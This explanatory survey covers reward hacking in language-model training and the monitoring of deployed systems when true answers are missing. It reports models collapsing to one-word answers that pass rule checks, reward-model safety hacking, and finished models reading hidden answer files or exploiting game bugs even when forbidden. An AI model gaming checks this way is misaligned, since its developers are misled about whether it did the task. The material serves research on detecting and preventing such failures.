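A milder form of caution reduces a reward in proportion to the doubt about it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, discounts rewards where several value estimates disagree or where human ratings vary, and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in simulated tasks. The human ratings were also simulated. The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest. Singha mentions a cleaning robot that hides rubbish instead of throwing it away. If every annotator sees the same tidy room, they will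 all rate it highly, and the ratings will not trigger a discount.

The worst-case rule is only as safe as its lower bounds. Suppose A's stated interval is [4, 5], but its true reward is 0. The rule still selects A, although C would have earned at least 3. This mistake is more likely than it may seem, because the rule selects the action with the highest lower bound, and a bound that is too high is more likely to be the highest.

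A lower bound that is too high can also make the agent discard good actions. If a developer had given A the interval [9, 10], the agent would have dropped C, whose upper bound is 8. An agent that observes its rewards can try A and discover that the interval is false, but unless it then restores C, it will never learn what C was worth.

False upper bounds can do similar damage during learning. In Liu and colleagues' example, the first action earns 6 on average and the second earns 6.5. If the second action's stated upper bound were 5.5, the agent would never estimate that action's reward above 5.5, so it would almost always take the first action, however long it learned.

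## What goes wrong when a model is optimised against a check?

A check that measures a model well may still work badly as a training signal. Measuring a model doesn't change its answers, but training it against the check makes every answer that passes more likely, so the model moves towards whatever passes most reliably. If those answers don't do the intended task, the model is reward hacking.

Reward hacking is possible when a check is incomplete or when it is faulty. Suppose a teacher asks for a 100-word summary of a chapter, and a program counts the words. Even if the program counts correctly, a hundred words of nonsense will pass, because length was only one of the things the teacher wanted. If the program counts spaces instead of words, fifty words with extra spaces between them will also pass. A better word counter would catch the extra spaces, but ruling out the nonsense requires a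 further check on the content.

Most of the experiments below use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or a judging model scores a language model's answers. In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

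Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If three answers out of four pass, each of the three gets an advantage of about 0.58 and the fourth gets about −1.73. A thorough answer and a one-word answer get the same advantage if both pass.

### A correct check that leaves slack

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on the public dataset IFTrain. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with rules on wording and format, such as a limit on how often a word may appear. A program checks the rules. The reward is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 1/256 otherwise, whether or not the answer addresses the request.

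The reward reached its maximum by step 180. Over the same period, the median length of the model's answers to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5, and by step 390 it was 18. At step 390, 38% of the answers had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times. The model answered "China" and received the full reward. Another asked how many solutions an equation had, and required quotation marks nested at least three levels deep. The model also received the full reward for its answer, a long string of quotation marks and numbers that ran up to 427.

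These answers still depend on the prompt, because they have to meet its rules, whereas the outputs that satisfied the walking-man constraint were constant. Nobody asked for short answers, but they became more common, probably because many rules are easier to meet in fewer words. If each sentence has a 2% chance of breaking a rule, a one-sentence answer passes 98% of the time and a 20-sentence answer about 67% of the time. GRPO then favours the one-sentence answer.

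Goldstein and colleagues built an alternative dataset, LIFT-Train, in which the model drafts a document on a given topic. Some requirements again concern wording and format, but others specify what the text must cover, such as the origins of the Ice Hockey World Championships. A second language model judges whether the text meets these content requirements. With this reward, the median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer under 30 words scored 0.8 or more.

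The table gives the model's scores, out of 100, on five benchmarks before training and at step 180. IFEval and IFBench check rules like those in IFTrain. LIFT-Bench uses the same kind of tasks as LIFT-Train. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench come from other researchers and also test content.

| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain: wording and format only | LIFT-Train: content included |
|---|---|---|---|
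| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

The IFTrain run raised the IFBench score by 16 points, so a developer who looked only at IFBench would have considered it a success. Benchmarks that include content can also show only a small drop when answers become much shorter. AdvancedIF fell by 1.8 points and ComplexBench by 0.8, although the model's typical answer had shrunk by three quarters. The losses may have been small because answers shrank most on prompts like those used in training.

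The two datasets also differ in their prompts. Most LIFT-Train prompts include an outline, which calls for a long answer whatever the reward. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on flat prompts, which have no outline and apply every rule to the whole answer, as IFTrain does. Length did not collapse in this run either, so the content requirements are the most likely explanation. However, the flat prompts were still requests for documents on topics from Wikipedia, while IFTrain's prompts came from people's conversations with chatbots. A cleaner test would keep IFTrain's prompts and add content requirements to their reward.

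Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), who released IFTrain and IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, had already noticed that training on the rules could make answers worse. Their remedy uses a reward model, a network that rates an answer's general quality. An answer that meets its rules earns a bonus or a penalty depending on that rating. Goldstein and colleagues object that a general rating doesn't separate how well an answer does the task from how well it follows the rules. Their comparison doesn't include a model trained with this remedy, so it is unclear which approach works better. Pyatkin and colleagues also acknowledge that many constraints people set in practice are not easy to test.

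### Staying near the starting model

The same fault appears in much larger models. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that judging models rated 9.33 out of 10. When a rule was added that the answer had to include exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This passed the check, but the judges rated it 2.00.

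Yoon and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, in five setups, on rules like IFTrain's. On average, the share of answers that met the rules rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the quality of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Training included a standard safeguard, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The penalty's weight was only 0.001, evidently too little to prevent the decline.

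They use Bayes' rule to explain what the reward leaves out. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

P(y | x, c) is proportional to P(c | x, y) · P(y | x).

The check measures the first factor on the right, which is the probability that the answer meets the constraints. The reward leaves out the second factor, which is the probability of the answer given only the request. The answer "China" meets the rule on repeated words, but it is an unlikely reply to a request for a chapter of history.

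Adding the missing probability to the reward did not work, because repeated phrases are highly predictable and the model learned to produce them. Yoon and colleagues instead reward answers whose probability falls within a band. Before training, the starting model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and one without. The average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of each answer, given only the request, marks the lower and upper ends of the band. The reward then depends on where a new answer falls:

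- below the band, it gets the ordinary reward for meeting constraints
- inside the band, it also gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint
- above the band, it gets nothing.

Suppose the band runs from −1.2 to −0.8. An answer that meets every constraint earns 1 at −1.5, 1.1 at −1.0 and 0 at −0.5. The 0.1 bonus can still matter because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If four answers meet every constraint and two of them are inside the band, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1. The advantages are +1 for the two inside the band and −1 for the other two, the same as if two answers had passed and two had failed.

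With this reward, 34.6% of answers met the rules and average quality was 4.59, slightly above its starting value. Keeping the quality meant losing more than half of the gain on the rules. On three other benchmarks, models trained with this reward beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 of 45 for models trained on the rules alone.

The band reduces slack by using the starting model's usual behaviour as a rough substitute for the missing requirements. It relies on the starting model already answering the request well, and a plausible answer can still be wrong. It also doesn't correct a check that applies the rules incorrectly.

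### A filter that lets some bad outputs through

Developers can also optimise without training, by having a model write several answers and keeping the best one. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a common procedure with three steps:

1. Sample N answers to the prompt.
2. Discard every answer that a safety model rejects.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest score from a reward model.

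Safety hacking occurs when the returned answer passes the safety model but is unsafe. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, pass the safety model and score higher than any safe answer. The procedure returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one of the N sampled answers is of this kind, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ. This probability is 1% with one answer, 14.9% with 16 and 63.4% with 100, even though the safety model is equally accurate in all three cases.

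Unsafe answers don't have to outscore every safe one for this to happen. Let A(t) be the probability that a sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe answer. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of safety hacking approaches 1 if some threshold t, which may rise with N, satisfies

N·A(t) → 0 and N·B(t) → ∞.

In other words, as the sample grows, the expected number of safe answers above the threshold shrinks to nothing while the expected number of unsafe ones keeps growing. For a fixed N, the chance of safety hacking is at least

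(1 − A(t))ᴺ − (1 − A(t) − B(t))ᴺ,

which is the probability that at least one unsafe answer and no safe answer scores above t. If A(t) is 0.01%, B(t) is 1% and N is 500, this is about 94%.

High average accuracy doesn't prevent safety hacking. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which the average errors of both the safety model and the reward model are as small as desired, but safety hacking still becomes almost certain with enough samples. If one answer in a thousand is unsafe but accepted by the safety model and given the top score by the reward model, the chance of selecting such an answer reaches 95% at about 3,000 samples.

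In their simulation, 39% of answers were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The safe answers had a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors were five times as large for the unsafe ones. The very highest scores therefore went mostly to unsafe answers that the reward model had greatly overrated. When the procedure returned an answer, that answer was unsafe 2.3% of the time with one sample and 99.96% of the time with 8,192 samples. With a random choice among the accepted answers, the unsafe rate stayed near 2.5%.

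The effect was smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues collected 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with the safety model Llama Guard 3 and ranked them with a reward model called Beaver. They used another classifier to identify unsafe answers. The rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. When they changed only the reward model, from Beaver to Skywork, the rate fell to 6.8% instead.

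Most of the difference came from prompts where both safe and unsafe answers passed the filter. With 256 samples, an unsafe answer outscored every safe one that passed in 11.7% of cases under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork. In another 1.6% of cases under either model, only unsafe answers passed.

Taking fewer samples would therefore have helped with Beaver but not with Skywork. It helps when the ranking favours outputs that the check wrongly accepts. In the 1% example, a developer can take at most five samples to keep the risk below 5%.

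Wachi and colleagues' own remedy keeps the final choice close to a random choice among accepted answers. Their method gives an answer more weight the further its score exceeds a cut-off, and no weight below it, then picks one at random according to the weights. Let κ be the unsafe share of accepted answers, and let C measure how strongly the method concentrates on some of them, with C = 1 for a purely random choice. Then

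chance of returning an unsafe answer ≤ κ + √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ)).

If κ is 2.5%, the limit is about 7.4% when C is 1.1 and about 18% when C is 2, however many answers the developer samples. The cautious method is another way of staying near the starting model, which here limits the damage from a faulty check. It doesn't remove unsafe answers that the filter let through, and it can make results worse when the reward model ranks answers well. With Skywork and 256 samples, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top-scoring answer.

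### Random errors in training

A check can wrongly accept a bad answer or wrongly reject a good one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that the balance between them depends on what the check tests and who built it. On a standard set of maths problems, a rule-based program had a wrong-rejection rate of 10.4% and made no wrong acceptances. Such programs may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. On the same problems, a judging model had a wrong-rejection rate of 16.2% and a wrong-acceptance rate of 33.6%.

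Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse errors that strike at random. If a is the wrong-acceptance rate and r is the wrong-rejection rate, a correct answer passes with probability 1 − r and an incorrect one with probability a. The gap between them is

J = 1 − a − r.

In the simplified model of GRPO, training improves the model if J is above zero, has no systematic effect if J is zero, and makes the model worse if J is below zero. If a is 30% and r is 20%, J is 0.5, and training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect check but reaches the same final accuracy. Random errors of either type therefore slow training without lowering final accuracy, as long as J stays positive.

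The two types of error may still slow training by different amounts. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 with a perfect check. Rad and colleagues' formulas suggest a reason, because the average difference in advantage between correct and incorrect answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When nearly all answers are wrong, a check with a = 60% and r = 10% passes about 60% of them, and the difference is about 0.6. With the two rates swapped, the check passes about 10%, and the difference is 1. Wrong acceptances therefore weaken the signal more while a model is still poor, and the reverse is true once it is good.

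*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results from a grid of error rates, also on programming tasks. With 50% wrong rejections and 5% wrong acceptances, the highest reward during training was 0.896, and with the rates swapped it was 0.878. When the lower rate was 15% instead of 5%, the reward was lower with more wrong rejections (0.860) than with more wrong acceptances (0.886). These differences can't show which error is worse in general, because the runs used a single random seed and swapping the rates changes the check's overall accuracy unless exactly half of the answers are correct.

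Full recovery is also not guaranteed under a KL penalty. According to Gupta and Joshi, training then settles at a level that depends on J, so random errors lower the final accuracy even in a long run. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point, which protects against other faults but can make random errors more harmful.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real checks often make the same mistake whenever an answer has a particular feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added such mistakes to a perfect check for arithmetic problems and trained two small language models against the altered check. When trained against the original check, the models improved from solving about 20% of the problems to about 90%.

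One version of the check rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. The mistake delayed training but didn't stop it, because the models still had to be correct to earn a reward. If a check rejects every answer in some subject, however, the model has nothing to learn from and stops improving in that subject.

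Wrong acceptances did far more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the check accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% for a perfect check. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The "Certainly" model mostly kept its correct working and put the word at the start. The "python" model began writing Python-like code and making up its output.

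Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common a word is at the start of training and how good the answers containing it are. If the word is common and comes with worse answers than average, rewarding it teaches the model to do the task badly. If it is common and comes with better answers, the model keeps some useful skill but stops improving once every answer passes the check. If it is rare and comes with bad answers, it usually becomes rarer and does no harm.

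A check's initial error rate is a poor guide to how much damage the check will do. Egashira and colleagues also tested a check that accepted wrong answers close to the right number. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and training stalled. They then halved the accepted range, so that only answers that were too high, or only answers that were too low, could wrongly pass. This check made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse models, probably because it pushed all their answers in one direction.

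The same thing happens with mistakes that nobody planted. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judging model tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another, half of the training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

But wrong acceptances don't always lead to collapse. In a study of incomplete programming tests, they raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.20. The models didn't learn to produce more of the wrong programs that passed. For comparison, correcting the wrong rejections of a real maths checker in another study raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

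Wrong acceptances are thus more dangerous than wrong rejections when a model can learn to produce them. Wrong rejections usually slow training and lower accuracy by a few points. This evidence comes from a narrow set of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used a Qwen model.

### Repairing one check with another

Rule-based maths checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an appeal, in which a small language model reviews some of the rejected answers. The reviews show how often the rules are wrong, and the method corrects the training updates for that error rate. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rules alone. An appeal can only turn a rejection into an acceptance, so the reviewing model's own wrong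 acceptances can enter the reward.

Content requirements can remedy slack, but they carry a similar risk because a program usually can't check them, and a model that judges them instead can be wrong. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judging model with human annotators on 305 cases. Its F1 score, averaged over acceptable and unacceptable answers, was 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judge wrongly rejected only 6 of 227 acceptable answers but wrongly accepted 45 of 78 unacceptable ones. With those rates, J would be about 0.4, which would be enough for training to work if the errors were random, but nothing ensures that they are.

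Part of the gain of almost 40 points on LIFT-Bench could also come from answers that the judge wrongly accepts, because the benchmark uses the same judge and scoring formula as the training reward. On the two outside benchmarks that test content, the gains were 0.9 and 0.3 points.

The formula is also more lenient than Goldstein and colleagues suggest. If a flat prompt has three rules on wording and three on content, an answer that meets only the wording rules gets half marks, whereas they expect an answer that meets only the formatting rules to earn almost nothing. This scoring was apparently enough to prevent the collapse, because an answer that also covers the content scores higher, and GRPO reinforces the difference.

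Narrow questions make a judge more reliable. In the annotators' cases, the judge received one requirement and only the passage it applied to. When it received the whole document and the full list of instructions instead, it accepted 68 of the 78 unacceptable answers, and its F1 score fell to 0.54.

Developers can also train a judge on the outputs that have fooled it. In one study in the survey, this cut wrong acceptances during training from an average of 655 to 42 per run and prevented all eight collapses that occurred with the original judge. A new search still found short phrases that made the improved judges accept 8.75% to 31% of bad answers.

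If a perfect check exists but takes too many resources to use all the time, developers can alternate it with the faulty one. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the perfect check once every ten steps mostly restored progress in the runs that had levelled off. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate and needed the perfect check every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing whatever fooled the faulty check and learned to combine it with correct working.

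### Stopping early

If quality rises before it falls, developers can stop training near the peak. Early stopping can help with either fault because it limits how far the model moves towards outputs that pass the check without being good. It doesn't improve the check, and developers can't tell from the reward when to stop, because the reward keeps rising or stays at its maximum while quality falls.

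No fixed number of training steps is the right stopping point in every case. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, the reward and true performance diverged after about 250 steps with a logic checker and about 450 with a judging model. The runs that collapsed into empty answers did so within about 170 steps. In the experiment with nearly correct numbers, training had stalled by step 50. Goldstein and colleagues' IFTrain model was already writing very short answers when its reward reached the maximum, so a developer who waited for the reward to level off would have stopped too late.

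Even without the right answers, developers can watch for symptoms such as a sudden drop in length or a phrase that appears in almost every output. Each symptom helps detect only the failures that produce it. For example, watching for a drop in length would have missed the "Certainly" answers, which were about as long as normal ones and contained mostly correct working.

When a check's errors are random, training needs more steps, so a developer who stops at the usual point gets a worse model than training against the check could have produced.

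### Hacking by finished models

Models may also exploit a check that they first encounter after training. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave twelve language models text games and planted shortcuts in files the models could open. In a word-guessing game, for instance, one file contained the answer. Software recorded each time a model used a shortcut, so the researchers didn't need a judge.

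The shortcuts include both kinds of fault. A word copied from the answer file is the right word, so the check is correct but doesn't cover how the player found it. In other games, a player could exploit a bug in the code for the rules, so the check itself was faulty. Averaged over the four types of shortcut, the models used one in 17.2% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They exploited bugs in 34.8% of the runs where they could, and read hidden answers in 12.7%. These figures may overstate deliberate cheating, because the software counts any reading of the answer file, even by a model that is only looking through the files.

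Five of the models also played games at several difficulty levels. They generally used more shortcuts as the games got harder and an honest win became less likely. In a separate test, three models played ten word games in a row and kept their memory between games. Once a model had used the shortcut, it almost always used it again.

The models used shortcuts less often when told to follow the rules, and even less often when explicitly forbidden to use hacks, but some still used them. These instructions don't change the check, so a run that uses a shortcut can still count as a win.

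## How can a deployed system be judged when right answers never arrive?

The developers of a deployed system want to know how often it is wrong and whether it is getting worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, points out that nobody can measure accuracy without correct answers, and treats their scarcity as a main theme of the field. Developers can still calculate limits on the error, look for proof of particular mistakes, or pay for the right answer in a few cases.

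### What intervals certify

Suppose a model predicts 7 in one case and 12 in another, and both targets lie in the interval [2, 10]. Each error is between the projection loss (the distance from the prediction to the nearer end, or zero if the prediction is inside the interval) and the worst-case loss (the distance to the farther end). The error is between 0 and 5 for the first prediction and between 2 and 10 for the second, so the mean error is between 1 and 7.5.

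When a target is known only to lie within an interval, bounding the difference between two models' errors gives a tighter comparison than bounding each error separately. Suppose the target is between 2 and 10, and two models predict 7 and 12. The first model's error is between 0 and 5, and the second's is between 2 and 10. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first model's error to be larger by as much as 3. But both errors depend on the same target. If the target is 10, the errors are 3 and 2. A lower target reduces the first model's disadvantage, and below 9.5 the first model has the smaller error. Its error can therefore be larger by at most 1, and it can be smaller by as much as 5. To compare models over many cases, developers can calculate this range for each case and average the lower and upper ends.

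When a model's predictions always fall inside their intervals, the lower limit on its error is zero, but its actual errors can still be large, however many cases there are.

Both limits can also be wrong if an interval doesn't contain the target. If the target in the first case is 14, the prediction of 7 is off by 7, although the calculated upper limit was 5. So when the lower limit rises over time, developers have to find out whether the model or the source of the intervals has got worse.

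### Small random audits

For many tasks, right answers can be found, but only with a lot of time or effort. A specialist may be able to spend a day on one output, or a laboratory may have a slow but accurate test. Developers can use these methods to audit a random sample of the outputs that passed every automatic check.

Suppose 1% of those outputs are faulty. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains no faults is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is smaller if the fault rate is higher. So if auditors find no faults in 300 outputs, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. When a sample of n outputs has no faults, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 outputs. If the auditors find one fault in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

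The calculation is the same whether a system has a hundred thousand outputs or ten million. But a 1% fault rate across ten million outputs means 100,000 faults, so a small audit can't rule out a rare fault that would be disastrous.

The sample has to be random because faults are often concentrated in particular kinds of output. Suppose 5% of outputs are long, and a fifth of the long ones are faulty but none of the short ones are. The overall fault rate is 1%, but reviewers who prefer short outputs could read thousands without finding a fault. Developers can include more long outputs if they choose at random within each group and weight the results to match actual use.

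The audit also has to come after training. Training can make a model produce more bad outputs that pass the checks, so an audit of an earlier version may not apply to the finished model. Each new version also needs a new sample. But if developers build 20 models that each have a 1% fault rate and audit 300 outputs from each, there is about a 63% chance that at least one audit finds no faults. Releasing a model because of that result would be a mistake, since its fault rate is still 1%.

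Auditors can miss faults. If they catch only half, finding none in a sample of 300 outputs shows that the fault rate is below about 2%, not 1%. Developers can estimate how many faults the auditors miss by adding outputs with known faults to the sample.

### Answers that contradict each other

A consistency test checks a system's answers to several questions against a rule that the right answers must satisfy, so it works even when those right answers are unknown. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50%. The model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team can't win the tournament without doing so. If it gives a lower number, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the test doesn't show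 which.

The size of a contradiction between a model's forecasts puts a lower limit on their error. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance to an event and a 70% chance to its opposite. The true chances add up to 100%, so the two errors must add up to at least 20 percentage points, and at least one forecast is off by 10 points or more. If the model had given 50% to both, the lower limit would be zero, but the event's true chance could still be 95%.

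Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect who should win. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, and in 0.09% of them the program's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. A search that gradually altered positions to widen the gap between scores found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, but the results of a targeted search don't show how often those failures occur in normal use.

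They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model, to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. A reader can see that these decisions are unreasonable without knowing whether any of the suspects would have reoffended.

A contradiction between a model's answers proves an error only if the rule they break is true. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the statement "My car has four wheels" supports the conclusion "I own a car". The conclusion no longer follows if "car" in the statement is replaced with "vehicle", so a model that changes its answer after this seemingly harmless rewording is right. To avoid relying on false rules, Zhou and colleagues apply the laws of formal logic and then translate the result back into ordinary language. For example,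 "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The translation can still introduce mistakes, so they also check a sample of the reported contradictions.

Newer models pass many of the simpler tests. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the models evaluated did very well on two rules, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that a forecasting system based on GPT-5.1 still contradicted itself when it answered related questions separately.

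### Consistent wrong answers

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how often consistent answers are correct. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and company accounts, then altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it or reordering the options. About 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the others, so consistency was useful evidence of correctness. But almost 90% of all answers were highly consistent, and these included 60% of the wrong answers. In 78% of the cases where a highly consistent answer was wrong, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

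Comparing the two models would not have solved the problem, because they shared 159 of these consistent errors, when about 45 would be expected if their errors were independent. Other studies also give reason to distrust repeated answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), when some models gave the same answer in at least 80% of attempts, that answer was wrong about half the time. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on.

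Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample before relying on consistency in a new field. In their data, about 6% of highly consistent answers were wrong, so a random audit of 100 such answers would have about a 0.2% chance of finding no errors.

Consistency may be more useful for comparing models. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters on ten logical rules. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the contradictory forecasts. They then calculated each forecaster's Brier score on questions that had already been settled, but only after its training data ended. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

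The most informative rule was that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters that broke this rule more on the news questions tended to be slightly more accurate. There were few forecasters, and stronger models may simply be better at both logic and forecasting. Developers also can't tell which rules are informative for a new type of question until some outcomes arrive.

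### Checks withheld from training

Developers who train a model to pass a check need other checks to find out whether it has improved in general. They should not use the other checks to train the model or to choose between versions of it.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. The adjustment made the forecaster more consistent on the rules it used, but did not reliably improve its consistency on the other rules or its accuracy. A forecaster could pass three of the ten consistency rules by always answering 50%.

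Fluri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%. But a developer who checked only opposites would have missed that serious contradictions rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for reworded questions, and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A.

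Training can improve both consistency and accuracy if it includes some real outcomes. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller language model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts for groups of related questions, using GPT-5.1's probabilities and written reasoning. The training loss penalised both contradictions and errors on past questions whose outcomes were known. On later questions, contradictions fell by 82% to 90% and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. A language model without this training removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

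A withheld check is most useful when it covers something training left out. Goldstein and colleagues trained a language model on rules of wording and format. The model also improved on a withheld test of similar rules, even as its answers shrank to a few words. A check on content would have been more likely to reveal the shrinking answers as a problem.

### Outcomes seen only after acceptance

A lender only finds out whether an applicant repays if it approves the loan. Outcomes that are seen only after certain decisions are called selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the same problem in bail decisions and medical diagnosis.

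Suppose a lender accepts 6,000 of 10,000 applicants and 5,700 of them repay. The lender sees that 95% of its acceptances were right, but has no evidence about its 4,000 rejections. Across all 10,000 decisions, 57% were right if every rejected applicant would have repaid, and 97% were right if none would have. Partial identification gives this range when outcomes are missing.

The lender could assume that rejected applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with similar records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which continues work by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and others, shows when such assumptions give an exact answer. Acceptance must not depend on unrecorded information that also affects the outcome, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of acceptance. A judge who reacts to something said in court but not written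 down violates the first condition, and a lender with a strict minimum income violates the second.

Retraining a system only on the cases it accepted can make it worse. In a toy example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the decision-maker accepts only one type of person, and every accepted case turns out well. Retraining on these cases moves the model to the edge of its permitted range, because the data contain no failures that would move it back.

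An audit can recover some missing outcomes but not others. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never occur. A patient whom doctors chose not to test either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test can reveal which. But a rejected applicant has no loan to repay, so the lender can learn whether such applicants would repay only by accepting some of them.

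Theorists study this problem as apple tasting, a model that *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) credits to Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines it as a setting where the learner labels each case 0 or 1 and sees the right label only when it predicts 1. With a spam filter, for example, users notice the spam that reaches their inbox but not the genuine messages the filter blocks. A learner that never accepts a doubtful case can repeat the same wrong rejection forever.

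Exploration fixes this, but it costs money. Suppose the lender lends to 100 randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise reject. It earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default. If 60 repay, it earns $6,000 and loses $40,000, so the experiment costs $34,000. In return, the lender learns that about 60% of rejected applicants would repay, give or take 10 percentage points. This narrows the possible range for the share of all its decisions that were right from 57–97% to about 69–77%.

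The experiment may also reveal a group worth accepting. If 95% of some group would repay, each loan to them would earn $45 on average, and about 760 such loans would recover the cost. In bail decisions, however, exploration means releasing people whom a judge considers dangerous, and the public suffers from any mistakes.

In the theory, successful learners make mistakes on a shrinking share of cases, so exploration can become rarer. This holds only if the relation between cases and outcomes stays the same, so a lender in a changing economy has to keep exploring.

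### Answering only where feasible models agree

A system can also abstain when the known limits don't determine the answer. If the correct model is in the feasible set and every feasible model gives the same answer to a question, that answer must be right. If their answers differ, the system can pass the question to a person. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed this rule for classification. When the prediction is a number, the system can answer if the feasible predictions are close together. If they range from 9.2 to 10.4, an answer of 9.8 is wrong by at most 0.6.

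This guarantee applies to each answer, not just to an average. A system that never answers also satisfies it, so developers have to measure how often the system abstains.

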